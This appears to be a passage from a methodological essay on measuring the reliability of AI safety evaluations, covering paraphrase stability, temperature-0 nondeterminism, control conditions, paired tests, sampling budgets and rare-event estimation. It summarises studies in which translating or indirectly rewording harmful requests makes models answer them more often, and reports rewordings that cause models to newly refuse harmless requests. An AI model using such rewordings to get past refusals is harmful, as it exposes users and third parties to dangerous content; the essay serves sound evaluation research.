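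The next step is to check that each rewording still asks for the same thing. Automatic filters can start this check. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* required its paraphrases of harmless requests to score at least 0.60 on similarity of meaning, to remove those that had drifted, and at most 0.90 on character overlap, to remove near-copies. Such filters are coarse, so Zhou and colleagues also had their judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare every rewording with its original. It judged that the intent was preserved in 91.9% of the paraphrases, 93.8% of the translations and 94.1% of the mixed-language versions, but in only 82.4% of the indirect versions, some of which had turned into abstract questions. The same judge later scored the answers for harm, so a misreading of a request could distort both results. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend an independent check.

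Finally, the judge should not know which wording produced an answer, because a judge who expects one wording to be dangerous may rate its answers more harshly. Zhou and colleagues gave the judge the original request as the reference for every answer, whichever wording the model had received. This blinds the judge only partly, because an answer in Chinese reveals which wording prompted it.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text

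The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, which ought to remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to how a service shares its hardware between users.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model's scores come from many such sums. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions. The scores for one user's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the service is. When the two highest-scoring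 tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ because each later token depends on the earlier ones.

Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large version of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for the same workload from 26 seconds to 42. A researcher who tests a commercial model through its public service can't apply the fix, because the provider controls the server.

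A change in the output text matters to a safety test only if it changes the label. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied between runs and found the variation negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that a model nearly certain to refuse will refuse every time, and that labels are most likely to change for borderline requests.

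The rate at which labels change at temperature 0 varies a good deal between studies. In the tool-calling test of Chen and colleagues, between 0.7% and 2.7% of items switched between right and wrong at least once in ten runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found higher rates when running 876 harmful requests five times each on four fairly small models. Depending on the model, 4.9% to 12.0% of the requests got different labels across the five runs at temperature 0, and 12.6% to 23.6% did at temperature 1. Part of this variation came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise floor even at temperature 0.

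### Ruling out other explanations

Repeating the original prompt measures that floor and rules out chance as the explanation for any larger effect. But the model might have reacted the same way to any edit. A second control tests this by changing only a spelling, such as from "color" to "colour". If the new spelling changes the harm rate as much as the wording under study (the target wording) does, the target wording has no special effect.

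But a spelling change is tiny, and the target wording may replace most of the request. The third control is therefore a neutral rewording that changes about as much text as the target wording does, but lacks the property the hypothesis is about. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the answers changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender in particular.

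Yang and colleagues then gave two Llama models 100 short descriptions of patients and asked three questions about each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They tested four kinds of edit, which made 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling of an unchanged prompt, so a study with only that control would have reported 14 findings. Twelve of the 14 disappeared when the edits were compared with paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens. Matching that share was important because, for one of the questions, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, even though all the paraphrases were supposed to keep the meaning.

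Such a strict control might hide real effects, so the researchers tested whether it did. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than with a paraphrase. The method also detected a weak bias in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, even though the final answer seldom changed. The researchers could detect this shift because they had the probabilities of both answers. Open-ended text has no such pair of probabilities, so an experiment on harmful output usually has to count labels, which is less sensitive. The control can also be too strict, because a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning will change some answers for good reason. An effect may therefore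 exist even if it doesn't exceed the control.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a formal tone makes a model more likely to give harmful answers. To test this, the researcher combines the controls by running the same set of requests under five conditions.

| Condition | Harm rate (invented) | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 10% | |
| Original wording, run again | 11% | Chance |
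| Spelling change only | 12% | Any edit at all |
| Neutral rewording in a plain tone, as long as the target | 24% | A longer or less familiar form |
| Target wording in a formal tone | 28% | |

The formal rewording raises the harm rate by 18 points, but the neutral rewording raises it by 14, which leaves 4 points, or 22% of the rise, for the formal tone. A researcher with only the first and last rows would have attributed all 18 points to formality. In log-odds, the formal tone's share is 17%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Even the 4 points could be noise, depending on the number of requests and samples. If the neutral rewording had scored 12%, the researcher could have attributed 16 of the 18 points to formality. The repeat and the spelling change would not have been enough to distinguish the two cases.

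Real experiments have produced a similar pattern. *The Quine Test* (2026) put a model's description of itself into the prompt and scored how closely its answers still matched its own baseline. The average score fell from 0.979 to 0.918. Unrelated text of the same length also lowered it, to 0.954 for text about ocean currents and 0.943 for text about everyday scenes, so any text of that length would have caused roughly half of the drop. Models differed widely, however. Grok 4.3 scored 0.968 with the unrelated text and 0.843 with the self-description, so the content caused most of its drop. Tests that rename an agent's tools likewise need a matched neutral name, to separate the effect of the new name's meaning from the effect of renaming the tool at all.

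A control can also turn out not to be neutral. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) studied models that play a character. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 17.3% when the system prompt described the character and 5.9% when five sample dialogues conveyed it instead. To test whether the dialogue format itself made the model safer, the experiment included five dialogues with no personality in them. The rate was 2.8%, compared with a baseline of 3.3%. The paper concludes that the format accounts for a substantial part of the gap. But the gap is over 11 points and the control shows an effect of only half a point, so the conclusion holds only if the format matters much more when a character is present. The control dialogues may not have been neutral, either. A set was written for each of 25 characters, and the rates still ranged from 0.6% to 9.1%, with the same characters at the top and bottom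 as in the main experiment. Chance is an unlikely reason, given about 1,200 responses per character. The paper suggests that the dialogues still carried hints of personality.

The last control applies the same rewordings to harmless requests. A rewording might raise the harm rate by weakening the model's safety training in particular, or by making its behaviour less consistent in general. If the model becomes more willing to answer everything, it should refuse fewer harmless requests. If its behaviour is generally unstable, it should start to refuse some harmless requests that it used to answer. An effect confined to harmful requests would point to safety training.

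### Comparing each request with itself

Sending every request in both wordings keeps differences between requests out of the comparison. The results then come in pairs, so they need a statistical test for paired data. McNemar's test is the standard choice for yes-or-no results.

Zhou and colleagues report a clear case. GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 28 of the 370 requests in English and to 50 in Chinese. Between the two versions, 24 requests went from safe to harmful and two went from harmful to safe, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

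| | Safe in Chinese | Harmful in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 318 | 24 |
| Harmful in English | 2 | 26 |

McNemar's test ignores the 344 requests with the same result in both languages, since they carry no information about which language is worse. If neither is worse, each of the 26 requests that changed was equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a coin. There is one way for none of 26 tosses to come up heads, 26 ways for exactly one to do so, and 325 ways for exactly two. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 2, in either direction, is therefore

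2 × (1 + 26 + 325) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 95,000. With 20 comparisons the threshold has to be stricter than 5%. The researchers used Holm's method, which compares the smallest of the 20 probabilities with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The translation result passes easily. An ordinary test that treated the 28 and the 50 as coming from two unrelated groups of requests would give a probability of about 0.008, which would not pass. The pairing makes the difference.

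McNemar's test detects only a net shift in one direction. If 13 requests had become harmful and 13 had become safe, it would have found no effect, even though the wording would have changed the outcome for 26 requests. In the tool-calling data of Chen and colleagues, for example, two versions of a prompt gave Gemini 3.5 Flash almost the same accuracy, 80.7% and 81.7%, but the published figures imply that 32 of 750 results differed, 20 in one direction and 12 in the other.

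The test is also weak when few requests change. In the 20 comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, between six and 64 requests changed, with a median of 26. If six change, even a 6-to-0 split gives a p-value of 0.03, which is above the study's corrected threshold. The researchers estimated that the tests had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if at least 78% of the changes went the same way. A non-significant result in this study is therefore poor evidence that a rewording made no difference.

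### What five wordings of 370 requests showed

Six of the 20 comparisons passed. One was the Chinese translation on GPT-4o-mini, and the other five were decreases in harm. For example, the harm rate of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 18.9% to 6.8% with the indirect version. Some of that fall occurred because the indirect rewording lost the intent of 17.6% of the requests. If those losses were spread evenly, they would have lowered the rate only to about 15.6%, so most of the fall needs another explanation. One possibility is that DeepSeek-V3 had written these versions itself. No rewording raised the harm rate on all five models.

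The averages don't show how much the results for individual requests changed. Zhou and colleagues counted the requests that drew harmful responses under some rewording. They also counted new refusals among 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a dataset that tests for excessive caution.

| Model | Harm rate, original wording | Highest harm rate of any single wording | Union rate | Requests newly harmful | Harmless requests newly refused |
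|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

One objection is that the union rate can only grow as wordings are added, so some increase over the original was guaranteed. The researchers reply that the union rate also exceeds the highest rate for any single wording, by 3.3 to 12.9 points, and that the margin of error excludes zero for every model. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a union rate can never be lower than the highest rate it includes, and it is higher if even one request fails under another wording but not under the wording with the highest rate.

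They also reply that five independent measurements at these harm rates would have produced union rates of 26% to 58%, well above the 12% to 28% they observed. They conclude that the extra failures are not simply the result of sampling five times. But chance alone can produce a low union rate if the risk is concentrated in a few requests. For example, a model might answer a fifth of requests harmfully half the time, whatever the wording, and never answer the rest harmfully. Its harm rate would be 10% in each run. The formula for independent measurements would predict a union rate of 41% after five runs, but the true rate would be 19%.

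Repeating the original wording is a much better way to test whether a change in wording caused the change in output. When Zhou and colleagues did this on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, no requests newly produced harmful output, although given the sample size, the true share could be as high as 1%. Rewording led to newly harmful output for 9.2% of requests on GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% on DeepSeek-V3, and chance can't explain a gap that large.

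Another weakness is that three of the four rewordings came from the same translation program, Google Translate. A quirk of that program could affect all three, so they are weaker evidence than three independent rewordings would be. The researchers admit this and point to the indirect version, which did not pass through the program. By itself, it made 4.1% of requests newly harmful on GPT-4o-mini, 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% on DeepSeek-V3. These rates are smaller, but they show that the effect isn't confined to translated text. It is unknown whether the effect would be as large with another translation program or with languages other than Chinese.

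The results for harmless requests suggest general instability. After rewording, models newly refused 6% to 18% of them, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 this share was larger than the share of newly harmful responses. Zhou and colleagues describe the evidence only as consistent with instability in both directions, because the harmless requests cover different topics from the harmful ones. The harmless requests were also meant to provoke unnecessary refusals, so they probably include many borderline cases, in which a small change can alter the outcome. The paper reports no repeat test for these requests, so we don't know what share of the new refusals would have occurred without rewording.

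The zero noise floor applies only to two models at temperature 0. The researchers argue that random sampling at higher temperatures would uncover more harmful answers, which would make their union rates a lower bound for real use. That is plausible for the total, but repeating the original wording at a higher temperature would also uncover more harmful answers, so the part due to wording could be larger or smaller than at temperature 0.

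The other three models might not have a floor of zero even at temperature 0, given that Larsen found that the label changed in 4.9% to 12.0% of requests. The two studies are not directly comparable, though. Larsen counted any change between three labels (refusal, partial help and full help), including changes towards safety, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted only requests that became harmful. Larsen also ran the judge at a temperature of 1, while Zhou and colleagues ran theirs at 0. Merging partial help with one of the other two labels cut the share of unstable requests in Larsen's data, pooled over all temperatures, from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on the label. The least stable requests in Larsen's test asked for copyrighted text, which Zhou and colleagues didn't include. Their requests covered only physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. These differences probably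 explain much of the gap between the two floors, but they don't show that the Gemini models have a floor of zero. If 2% or 3% of requests became harmful on Gemini 2.5 Flash when nothing had changed, that would account for about half of its 5.4%.

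## How many wordings and samples does an estimate need?

A researcher who plans to collect 300 outputs can draw them all from one wording or spread them over many. Sampling one wording repeatedly averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it can't show whether that wording is unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

### Splitting a budget between wordings and samples

A user might phrase the same harmful request in many ways, and each wording has its own true harm rate. To estimate the average rate across all these wordings, a researcher picks *M* of them at random, draws *k* outputs from each, and calculates the harmful share of all *Mk* outputs.

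This estimate has two sources of error. The first is the choice of wordings. If the true rates have a variance of *B* between wordings, the average of *M* of them has a variance of *B*/*M*. The second is the choice of outputs. One output from a wording with harm rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If *W* is the average of that quantity over all wordings, the *Mk* outputs contribute *W*/(*Mk*). The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

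variance of the estimate = *B*/*M* + *W*/(*Mk*).

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and an estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value. More samples per wording reduce only the second term of the variance, while more wordings reduce both.

Suppose that the average harm rate is 50% and the standard deviation between wordings is 25 points. Then *B* is 0.25², or 0.0625, and *W* is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.0625, or 0.1875. With 300 outputs in total, the standard errors are:

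| Wordings | Samples of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 25.1 points |
| 3 | 100 | 14.6 points |
| 10 | 30 | 8.3 points |
| 30 | 10 | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3.5 points |
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 points |

With one wording, even a million more samples would leave the standard error at 25 points. The usual formula for a proportion, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives at most 2.9 points for 300 outputs, however many wordings produced them. If only one wording was tested, that figure is correct for that wording but too small by a factor of almost nine for the request in general.

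The benefit of extra wordings depends on how much the rate of harmful output varies between them. If the average rate is 10% and the standard deviation between wordings is 3 points, going from one wording to 30 lowers the standard error only from 3.5 points to 1.8.

The design in the last row of the table, with one output per wording, gives the most precise average but can't show whether wording has any effect. If each of the 300 wordings had a harm rate of 50%, about 150 outputs would be harmful. The same would happen if half the wordings always produced harmful output and the other half never did. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs at least two samples from some of the wordings.

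Writing and checking a new wording also costs more than drawing another output. If a new wording costs *c* times as much as an output, setting *k* near √(*cW*/*B*) gives the most precise estimate for a given budget. In the example above, that means six samples per wording if *c* is 12.

All of this assumes that the researcher chose the wordings at random from those the claim covers, and the formula can't correct for a biased choice. Nobody has a list of every way to phrase a request, and a few versions from one translation program are not a random selection.

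### Requests vary as well

Most safety tests cover hundreds of requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for test questions, treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody has written down. If *n* questions are answered *K* times each, the variance of the mean score is (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*, where *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the average variance within a question.

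Resampling therefore soon stops helping much. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the estimate by a third, four cut it by half, and even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If each answer is a single token, true or false, temperature 0 turns every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0. In the same example, that triples the variance between questions, which resampling can't reduce.

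Several wordings of one request are not independent evidence about the model's average harm rate. Miller treats such groups of related questions as clusters and calculates a larger, clustered standard error. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems that each appear in several languages, the clustered standard error for Anthropic models was 1.62 points, against 0.86 when he treated every translation as a separate question. On DROP, a set of questions about short passages, clustering tripled the standard error.

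Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to generate maths problems affects the precision of a score. Scores based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, with ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates were about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

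This seems to favour more requests over more wordings, contrary to the first table. The two results answer different questions. In the table there is only one request, and all the uncertainty about its harm rate comes from wordings and outputs. For an average over many requests, differences between requests usually matter more. With *R* requests, *M* wordings of each and *k* samples of each wording, the variance is

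*A*/*R* + *B*/(*RM*) + *W*/(*RMk*),

where *A* is the variance between requests. For a fixed number of outputs, the best choice under this formula is to use as many requests as possible, with one wording each.

But the formula assumes that a wording affects each request independently. Translating all the requests into Chinese, for example, may raise or lower every harm rate together. That shared effect adds a term *S*/*M*, where *S* is the variance of the effect between styles of rewording. Using more requests doesn't reduce this term.

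Suppose the average harm rate is 10%, and the standard deviations are 20 points between requests, 10 points between wordings of the same request and 3 points between styles. With 1,000 outputs, testing 1,000 requests in one style gives a standard error of 3.1 points, while testing 200 requests in five styles each gives 2.1 points. A style effect of only 3 points, shared across requests, is therefore enough to reverse the advice to use one wording per request.

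Researchers can rarely estimate *S* well from the test itself, because five styles give only five data points. With a single style, they can't estimate it at all. When there are few templates, Qiu takes the missing variance from an earlier experiment. A correction factor from a pilot on 15 other questions restored the coverage of the intervals for single-attempt scores to between 93% and 98%. For scores that counted success in any of 16 attempts, coverage was still too low after the correction, at 76% in the worst case. A safety test that counts an attack as successful if any of several tries works could have the same problem.

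### How much spread comes from chance

The spread between the highest and lowest harm rate is easier to misread than the average, because sampling noise tends to widen it. Suppose a researcher tests five copies of a prompt whose true harm rate is 50%, drawing 300 samples for each copy. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.9 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of five independent normal values is 2.33 standard errors, so the spread will average about 7 points even though the prompts are identical. With 37 copies, the expected gap is about 4.3 standard errors, or 12 points.

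This gets much worse with fewer samples per wording. Thirty identical copies of the prompt, with ten samples each, have an expected spread of 62 points from chance alone. That design did well for estimating an average, but it can't reliably measure the spread between wordings.

The standard deviation between wordings is a better measure, because the researcher can subtract the variance due to sampling. In the first example, with 30 wordings and ten samples each, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 28.5 points, or a variance of 0.081. Sampling contributes *W*/*k*, or 0.019, and subtracting it leaves 0.0625, the square of the true 25 points. If the wording had no effect, the measured standard deviation would still be about 16 points, but the subtraction would leave roughly zero.

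Another check is to shuffle the harm labels among the wordings within each request and recalculate the spread. Doing this a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a spread as large as the observed one. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this kind of test on 50 prompts for judge models, to test whether features such as length or sentence structure affected how well different judges agreed. The features seemed to explain between 26% and 48% of the variation, but random groupings of the same prompts explained just as much, so there was no evidence that any of the features mattered.

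An experiment with one output per prompt can't make this correction, because all of the sampling variation looks like an effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) estimated that 10% to 34% of the variance in its results came from repeated sampling. The share may be quite different for harmful output, but the results for creative tasks show that it isn't always small.

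### Testing many wordings and reporting the worst

Comparing many wordings with the original produces false positives for the same reason. With 37 wordings there are 36 comparisons. If none of the rewordings had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 84%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.14% here. Holm's method, which Zhou and colleagues used, gives the same protection and detects at least as many effects.

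Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive. A researcher screening hundreds of wordings for a follow-up may accept a few false positives. Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, and they miss fewer real effects.

Correction has a price in data. To keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the Bonferroni threshold for 36 tests, a researcher needs about twice as many requests as for a single test. Miller gives a formula for planning this:

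number of requests = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × variance of the paired difference / (smallest effect of interest)².

For a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detection, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. In the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, the median share of requests whose label changed was 7%. At that share, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 600 requests for a single test and 1,150 at the strictest threshold for their 20 comparisons, but they had only 370.

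The measured harm rate of the worst wording is also biased upwards, because a wording can rank worst by being more dangerous, by chance, or both. If 37 identical prompts have a true rate of 50%, the highest measured rate will average 56% with 300 samples per prompt. With 30 such prompts and ten samples each, it will average 81%. Correcting the significance test doesn't remove this bias from the estimate.

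Fresh samples remove the bias that comes from selecting the worst wording. The researcher picks the worst wording from one set of outputs, draws a new set from that wording, and reports only the new rate. Abid and colleagues did something similar when they retested their six best adjectives. Using new requests as well is better still, since the wording may have come out worst because it happened to suit the first requests. The new rate is then an unbiased estimate for that wording, although another wording may be worse.

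An alternative is to fit a hierarchical model to all the data at once. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses such a model to estimate each group's rate together with the variation between groups. It does this by partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has little data or the groups differ little.

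Suppose one wording produces harmful output in all ten samples. If harm rates across wordings average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a standard model of this variation estimates that wording's rate at 88%. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the estimate is 55%, because luck is then the more likely explanation for the result.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that estimating everything in one statistical model makes a separate correction for multiple tests unnecessary. That works well if the wordings resemble one another. But if one wording is dangerous for a reason the others don't share, the model will pull that wording's estimate towards the average, even though it is the wording that matters most in a safety test. Either way, fresh samples from the suspicious wording would show whether it is dangerous.

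These models also help with small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that standard error bars are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. If 30 draws produce no harmful outputs, for example, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width. They recommend Bayesian intervals or other methods designed for small samples. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adds samples until such an interval is as narrow as the researcher specified in advance. This is safer than stopping as soon as a difference looks significant, because repeated checks make it more likely that a difference will look significant by chance.

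### Are three samples per request enough?

Larsen gives the most specific advice on the number of samples. In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered the 876 harmful requests at four temperatures with five random seeds. This made 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 answers in total. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received answers with different labels (refusal, partial help or full help) across the 20 samples.

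Larsen then took the most common of the 20 labels as the correct one and checked how often smaller samples agreed with it. One sample agreed 92.4% of the time, three samples 95.0%, five 96.3% and ten 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per request for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about releasing a model.

The 20 answers mix four temperatures, so some of the disagreement comes from changing the temperature. With the temperature fixed, one answer agreed with the label counted as correct between 94.2% and 97.7% of the time, and a sample of three agreed at least 97.2% of the time. But that label was the most common of only five answers, and the smaller samples came from those same five. This overlap inflates the figure for three answers, just as it would guarantee 100% agreement for a sample of all five.

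Giving each request the most common label among its samples is a bigger problem for safety, because it can hide occasional harmful answers. If a request gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, two or more of three samples will be harmful only 2.8% of the time, so taking the majority detects the problem less often than a single sample would. Counting the request as harmful if any of the three answers is harmful raises the chance of detection to 27%. For a request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, that chance is only 3%.

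A majority label can leave out harmful answers. In Larsen's data, at least one of the 20 answers gave full help in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. For those combinations, the paper reports a median of two attempts until the first such answer. But the 454 include few of the combinations that rarely produce a harmful answer. One with a 1% chance of a harmful answer per draw would be missed 82% of the time, because none of its 20 answers would be harmful.

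Three samples per request can still be enough to estimate the average harm rate over many requests. For 876 requests, they make 2,628 outputs, about 26 of which would be harmful if the average rate were 1%. That is enough to estimate the average reasonably well, but not to show which requests are dangerous. For harms that occur once in tens of thousands of answers, direct sampling requires too many outputs to be practical for either purpose. Samples of one wording, however many, also give no information about other wordings.

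### How published safety tests handle chance

Few papers on attacks report this kind of analysis. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, examined 40 papers that measure attack success rates and found that only four used any statistical methods. They add that a strict count would exclude two of these, which used statistics for other purposes. The other two reported precision and recall, which measure a classifier's accuracy but don't test whether a result could be due to chance, so the strictest count could be zero. The researchers chose the 40 papers themselves, but the review of benchmarks cited by Ulurmak and Kurban also found such methods to be rare.

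Their own experiment used 520 harmful requests and seven open models with at most eight billion parameters. They could switch three parts of the prompt on or off: a standing instruction to behave safely, an instruction about the format of the answer, and an attack. With one type of attack, removing the safety instruction raised the attack success rate from 22.1% to 31.2% on a Llama 2 model and from 1.5% to 6.5% on a Llama 3 model, but lowered it from 96.2% to 92.9% on one version of a model called Zephyr. Removing the format instruction lowered the rate on that Zephyr model far more, from 96.2% to zero.

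Of the paper's 20 comparisons for this attack, 18 were significant at the 5% level. All 18 remain significant after Holm's correction for 20 tests, so multiple testing doesn't explain them. The main test, the Mann-Whitney test, treats the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated requests, although both conditions used the same 520 requests. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so this choice is unlikely to have created the effects. Llama 2's rate with all three parts switched on appears in three comparisons, as 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2%, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

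Some of the printed rates are easy to misread. In the comparison with and without the attack, one model's rate without the attack appears as 0.57 in a column of percentages, but the appendix gives 57% for the same set-up. A reader who took the column literally would think the attack raised that model's rate from 0.57% to 8%, when it lowered the rate from 57%.

Machado and colleagues conclude that a test with a single prompt configuration can mislead, and their numbers support that. The experiment is weaker evidence about small changes in wording, because it shows that whole components of a prompt matter. Adding a safety instruction changes what the prompt asks for, and an attack is meant to change the outcome, so an effect from either is less surprising than an effect from a paraphrase.

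Chance can also affect results during training, before anyone writes a prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models, which means they trained the existing models further on new data. They used two ordinary instruction datasets without safety-related questions and repeated each run with five random seeds. Including a control experiment, this produced 150 versions of the models. They gave each version the same 440 harmful requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

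Fine-tuning on the original datasets raised the harm rate substantially in every case, but the size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme example, the same Llama model, trained on the same data for the same time, fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests depending on the seed. Some of that gap is probably chance. With five runs and a true rate near 78%, sampling alone would separate the highest and lowest results by about 4.6 points on average, and the largest gap among many groups would usually be wider than that. But the rates also varied between seeds at temperature 0, where sampling plays almost no part, so the training seed probably has its own effect.

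That variation was large enough to change conclusions. On average, the Llama versions were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have found the opposite. A later paper, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), found that conclusions about fine-tuning also depend on the benchmark and the judge.

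The training seed doesn't matter for a claim about one finished model, because users will only use that version. But if the claim is about a training method, the seed adds variance to the estimate that only more training runs can reduce. Fraser and colleagues recognise the cost of these runs and ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model may be worth more than one run each of five models.

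## How far does rephrasing move the probability of a rare harmful answer?

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests once in every 1,000 tries. A test that draws one answer per request would find no harmful answers 73% of the time, although a million such requests would produce about 1,000. With greedy decoding, the test would never find any.

Much smaller probabilities still matter when a model has many users. A harm with a probability of one in a million occurs once on average over a million requests. The chance that it occurs at least once is

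1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A million requests produce one harmful answer on average, but some runs of a million produce none and others produce two or more, so the chance of at least one is below 100%. Angell and colleagues use the same example in a footnote but put the chance at about 100%, because they approximate it by the expected number of harmful answers. That approximation works only when the expected number is well below 1.

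*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If every message had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there would be about 2,500 harmful answers a day. But most messages don't ask for anything harmful. If only one message in 1,000 carried that risk, the expected number would be 2.5 a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day would be 92%.

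### Repeating a request 10,000 times

Brute-force testing for such harms means asking the same question thousands of times. When Angell and colleagues did this with their 313 requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% with one greedy answer to 63.9% with 10,000 samples. The same increase in sampling raised it from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the five models.

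The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples. For example, suppose Model A answers 10% of requests harmfully one time in ten, and Model B answers 60% of them harmfully one time in 1,000. Neither ever answers the rest harmfully. With one sample per request, A's harm rate is 1% and B's is 0.06%. With 10,000 samples per request, A has answered 10% of the requests harmfully at least once and B has answered 60%. Model A does more harm if people ask once and give up, but Model B gives harmful answers to more of the requests if people keep asking, so a larger sample doesn't show which ranking is right.

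The judge's mistakes also add up over 10,000 samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The judge was probably more accurate than that on Olmo-3-7B, where only 17.9% of requests had any flagged answer. If its errors were spread evenly over requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one answer in 50,000. The same error rate on Llama-3.1-8B would account for flagged answers on about 18% of requests, far below the 74.0% observed. But the error rate could be higher on Llama's answers, so the 74.0% may still include many false positives.

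### Estimating a rare probability from a few hundred samples

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events, because drawing 10,000 answers to every rewording of every request would take a lot of compute. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimated probability for the alteration.

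The correction follows from the definition of the harm probability. Let *p*(*x*) be the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The probability of harm is the sum over all possible answers

P(harm) = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*).

If *q*(*x*) is the altered model's probability of giving the same answer, multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

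P(harm) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

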